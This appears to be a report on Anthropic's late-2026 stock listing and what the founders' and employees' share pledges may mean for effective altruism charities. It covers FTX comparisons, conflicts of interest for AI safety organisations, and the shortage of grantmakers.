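An Anthropic employee warned in the comments that preparing to list shares does not mean a company has decided to do so, and that it would be a mistake to count on a listing. The post's writer added a note to it. Anthropic went public seven months later. The company and some existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, and trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November (Anthropic, 2026). That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

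The spring calculation, which used stakes of 1.8 per cent, no longer works at that valuation. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports that the co-founders hold nearly identical stakes of about 240 million shares each. Each stake is about 1.3 per cent of the company after the listing. At 1.8 per cent, the pledges would come to $151 billion, about a third too high.

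| | Value of Anthropic | Value of the founders' pledges | Years of Coefficient Giving's 2025 technical safety grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding round, February 2026 | $380 billion | $38 billion | 270 |
| Speculative market, spring 2026 | $850 billion | $86 billion | 610 |
| Listing price, 18 November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $112 billion | 800 |
| Closing price, 23 November 2026 | $1.6 trillion | $118 billion | 850 |

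Charities cannot count on any of this money. In its filing with the American securities regulator, Anthropic describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and they have no legal force. The founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom. They also face a lock-up of up to a year after a listing, during which insiders may not sell shares, although they may be able to sell some after about six months. A reader of the spring post had proposed a project to make the pledges binding, and conceded that the subject was sensitive.

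Two other channels are firmer than the founders' pledges. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. About half of its staff have also joined a programme for donating shares. Canelakes reports a TechCrunch estimate that, at a share price of about $95, the employees' pledges were worth $23 billion and the company's match $53 billion. Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* describes what this giving costs the company's other owners. Together with the founders' pledges, these channels were worth about $260 billion on 23 November.

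Most of the expected Anthropic money may go to causes unrelated to AI safety. The Public Benefit Fund might make payments directly to groups of people, such as workers affected by AI, and has set no timetable. Anthropic's first gifts under a separate $50 million commitment went to a food bank, a homeless shelter and other charities in the San Francisco area. But if the founders kept their word and gave just a twentieth of their pledged shares to technical safety research, those shares would be worth $5.6 billion at the listing price, or 40 times Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants.

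### How far the comparison with FTX holds

Even before Anthropic's shares were listed, the situation felt familiar to some members. About six months before FTX failed, abrahamrowe had drafted a forum post about the movement's support for Carrick Flynn, a candidate for Congress. In it, abrahamrowe warned that a single bad news article could ruin the movement's reputation. abrahamrowe never published the draft and, regretting that, spoke up when the same unease returned in May 2026.

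abrahamrowe wrote that getting a project funded in the FTX period "basically required that you had a pulse and sounded like an EA". Now, according to the post, people were being offered very well-paid jobs with no clear benefit to the world and advised to move to San Francisco for 10 to 1,000 times more influence over the future. abrahamrowe was leaving a job to start a charity with one narrow purpose, and felt constant, subtle pressure from other effective altruists to choose money and power instead. abrahamrowe did not accuse Anthropic of fraud, and acknowledged that its money would probably do good.

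The commenter Denkenberger replied that the Future Fund had paid only for long-term projects, so charities for the global poor and for animals had never found money easy to get. Many well-qualified people still could not find a job in the movement, where a vacancy draws roughly 30 to 300 applicants. abrahamrowe agreed that the description had been too broad. Another commenter, Mjreard, thought that people disagreed with abrahamrowe about what does the most good, and that they should argue about particular projects instead of a general mood. This is a fair criticism of the post as evidence, since it mainly reports abrahamrowe's own experience, although abrahamrowe had felt the same way once before and had been right to worry.

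Anthropic has little in common with FTX legally. FTX gave away money it owed to its customers, which is why recipients had to return so much of it. Anthropic sells a product, and its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. Its donors will be giving away shares they own, so a court is unlikely to make recipients return the money. Greg Colbourn nonetheless told abrahamrowe that Anthropic was "far far worse than FTX", because he believes it is endangering everyone alive. A charity that shares his view has good reason to refuse Anthropic money even if the donors acquired it lawfully and honestly.

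The community now depends less on one person. Bankman-Fried and a few colleagues controlled nearly everything that FTX gave, while Anthropic's seven founders and some 2,600 employees will make their own choices about giving. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports the view of Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, which works in one of the areas that Good Ventures left. Shorb thinks effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, and that mid-sized donors will matter a great deal.

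However, all these donors hold the same shares, so a fall in the price would affect them all at once. The price fell from $97.17 at the close of the first day's trading to $87.64 two trading days later, on 23 November. This reduced the value of the founders' pledges by almost $13 billion, about 90 times what Coefficient Giving granted for technical safety in 2025. Some of the movement's older donors invested early in the company and are exposed as well. Donors who work together may also share opinions about which research deserves support.

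People are again planning around money that has not arrived, though more carefully than in 2022. Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026, partly because it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has arranged a larger supply of the mobile phones that recipients need. Both steps would be useful even if the expected money never arrived. People who leave a job or found an organisation because of a funding promise that someone else can withdraw face a greater risk, as people did when they relied on the Future Fund. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. They may then put the shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no deadline for paying anything out.

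Wealthy donors can also discourage criticism without asking for silence. One reader of *The funding conversation we left unfinished* had spoken to Bankman-Fried and recalled being afraid to insult him even after the crash, in case he became powerful again. Under abrahamrowe's post, JamesÖz wrote that more and more people and organisations seemed to be pretending to be interested in effective altruism to improve their chances of a grant. Some things have improved since 2022, when the forum's critics worried mostly about how easy money affected its recipients. This time several critics asked about the donors' interests, and readers gave abrahamrowe's post more than 400 points. But an individual who posts on a forum risks less than an organisation with salaries to pay, and outsiders can't easily tell when an organisation has decided not to say something.

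The most serious difference from FTX, and one that counts against Anthropic, is that many AI safety organisations have the job of judging the company. They test its models, comment on its policies and advise governments on how to regulate it. Hardly any of the Future Fund's grantees had the job of judging crypto exchanges. Another forum writer asked what would happen if an AI company's staff became the main funders of the bodies meant to oversee it.

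Giving the shares away would not fully remove the founders' interest. A special share will give them joint control of 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters. Sataua explains that each founder keeps a say in how to use it as long as they hold at least 2 per cent of the ordinary shares they had at the listing. A founder could therefore give away 98 per cent and still help to run the company, although a separate trust can appoint most of its board. Moskovitz and Tuna have gone further in one respect, moving their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. A reader of jenn's post noted that this may pass the conflict of interest on to whoever now holds the shares.

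The same reader gave the example of campaigns to pause AI development, which donors whose wealth depends on a frontier lab have an obvious reason not to fund. The reader was more worried that, without being asked, members would stop defending a pause in public, or grantmakers would stop recommending such campaigns even to clients with no stake in AI. Critics could also portray any group that took the money as a lobbying arm for Anthropic's shareholders. Some outsiders were already hostile, and within a day of the listing, Shultz (2026) complained in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that it had enriched effective altruists, including some who were "hiding in plain sight".

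The reader proposed that organisations disclose how much of their income comes from people with a large stake in AI companies and limit how much of their budget this money makes up. The reader also proposed that the most sensitive groups refuse large gifts from such people, and said other donors could help by giving these groups longer grants that are hard to cancel. According to jenn, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, already refuses money from AI companies. Somebody asked whether this rule would cover a gift from an engineer at one, and jenn did not say.

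These limits are sensible, and much more specific than anything the movement adopted before FTX failed. But they would cost some groups a lot of money, and the organisations with the strongest reason to refuse Anthropic money may have few other funders to ask. METR, the evaluation organisation that Benton later joined, was on Todd's list of those that had received nothing from Open Philanthropy recently, and its spending on computing power was growing fast.

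### The shortage of grantmakers

According to the spring post, the real problem was that hardly anyone was available to give the money away well, not that there was too much of it. In November 2025 Coefficient Giving had three people assessing grants on its technical safety team, or one for every $47 million the team awarded that year. Longview had six people working on AI grants. Julian Hazell of Coefficient Giving guessed that between 30 and 60 people in the world did this work seriously.

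Hazell also supplied the best evidence that more staff would help. When the technical safety team tripled in size, its grants grew about three and a half times, and he saw no fall in the good done per dollar. The team had apparently been missing good projects because it lacked time to examine them. Tyler John, a grantmaker who used to work at Coefficient Giving, remembered promising proposals waiting too long or being rejected for the same reason. However, Hazell was relying on his employer's judgement of its own grants, and John on his memory. Neither account shows whether the pattern would hold if the money grew tenfold.

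The number of grantmakers needed depends heavily on how much of the new wealth goes to AI safety. If the founders put their whole pledge into foundations that spend 5 per cent a year, roughly the minimum under American law, those foundations would spend $5.6 billion a year at the listing price. If a tenth of that went to technical safety research, about 12 more people working at Coefficient Giving's 2025 pace could distribute it. If half did, the field would need 60 more, which equals the highest estimate of how many people do the job now. It would also need enough good organisations to receive the grants, and the spring writer thought those were scarce too.

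This shortage applies mainly to AI safety. Denkenberger pointed out that donors could spend very large sums on cash for poor families or stockpiles of protective equipment without many effective altruists to do the work, and cited an estimate that the movement's causes could use about $1 trillion.

A rush to hand out money could still attract the wrong people. One reader of jenn's post observed that the most valuable new projects are often the hardest to assess, and therefore the easiest to fake. The reader suggested that applicants first show some original work on the problem they want to solve. *Incoming money, integrity, and collective action problems*, another forum post, warned of dishonest fundraising and of everybody pitching to Anthropic's staff at once. It gave the example of a donor at a party who likes the person they are talking to but wonders whether that person will ask for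 money next week. It advised people who do not work for a fund to leave the pitching to others.

That advice would help the donors, but it would also send much of the money through a few funds, restoring some of the concentration that new donors were supposed to reduce. The spring writer wanted grantmakers who disagreed with Coefficient Giving about which AI risks are greatest, such as people who worry more about AI concentrating political power than about humans losing control of it. Individual donors can also pay for lobbying, which a private foundation such as Good Ventures can hardly support.

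One commenter doubted that Anthropic's shareholders would ever pay for serious opposition to their industry. The commenter expected the money to go toward hiring many technical researchers, whose work would reassure the public while the companies raced ahead. The spring writer broadly agreed that most of the money would go to technical research, but thought such research was worth doing. In a follow-up post, they urged individual donors to give to lobbying and advocacy groups instead.
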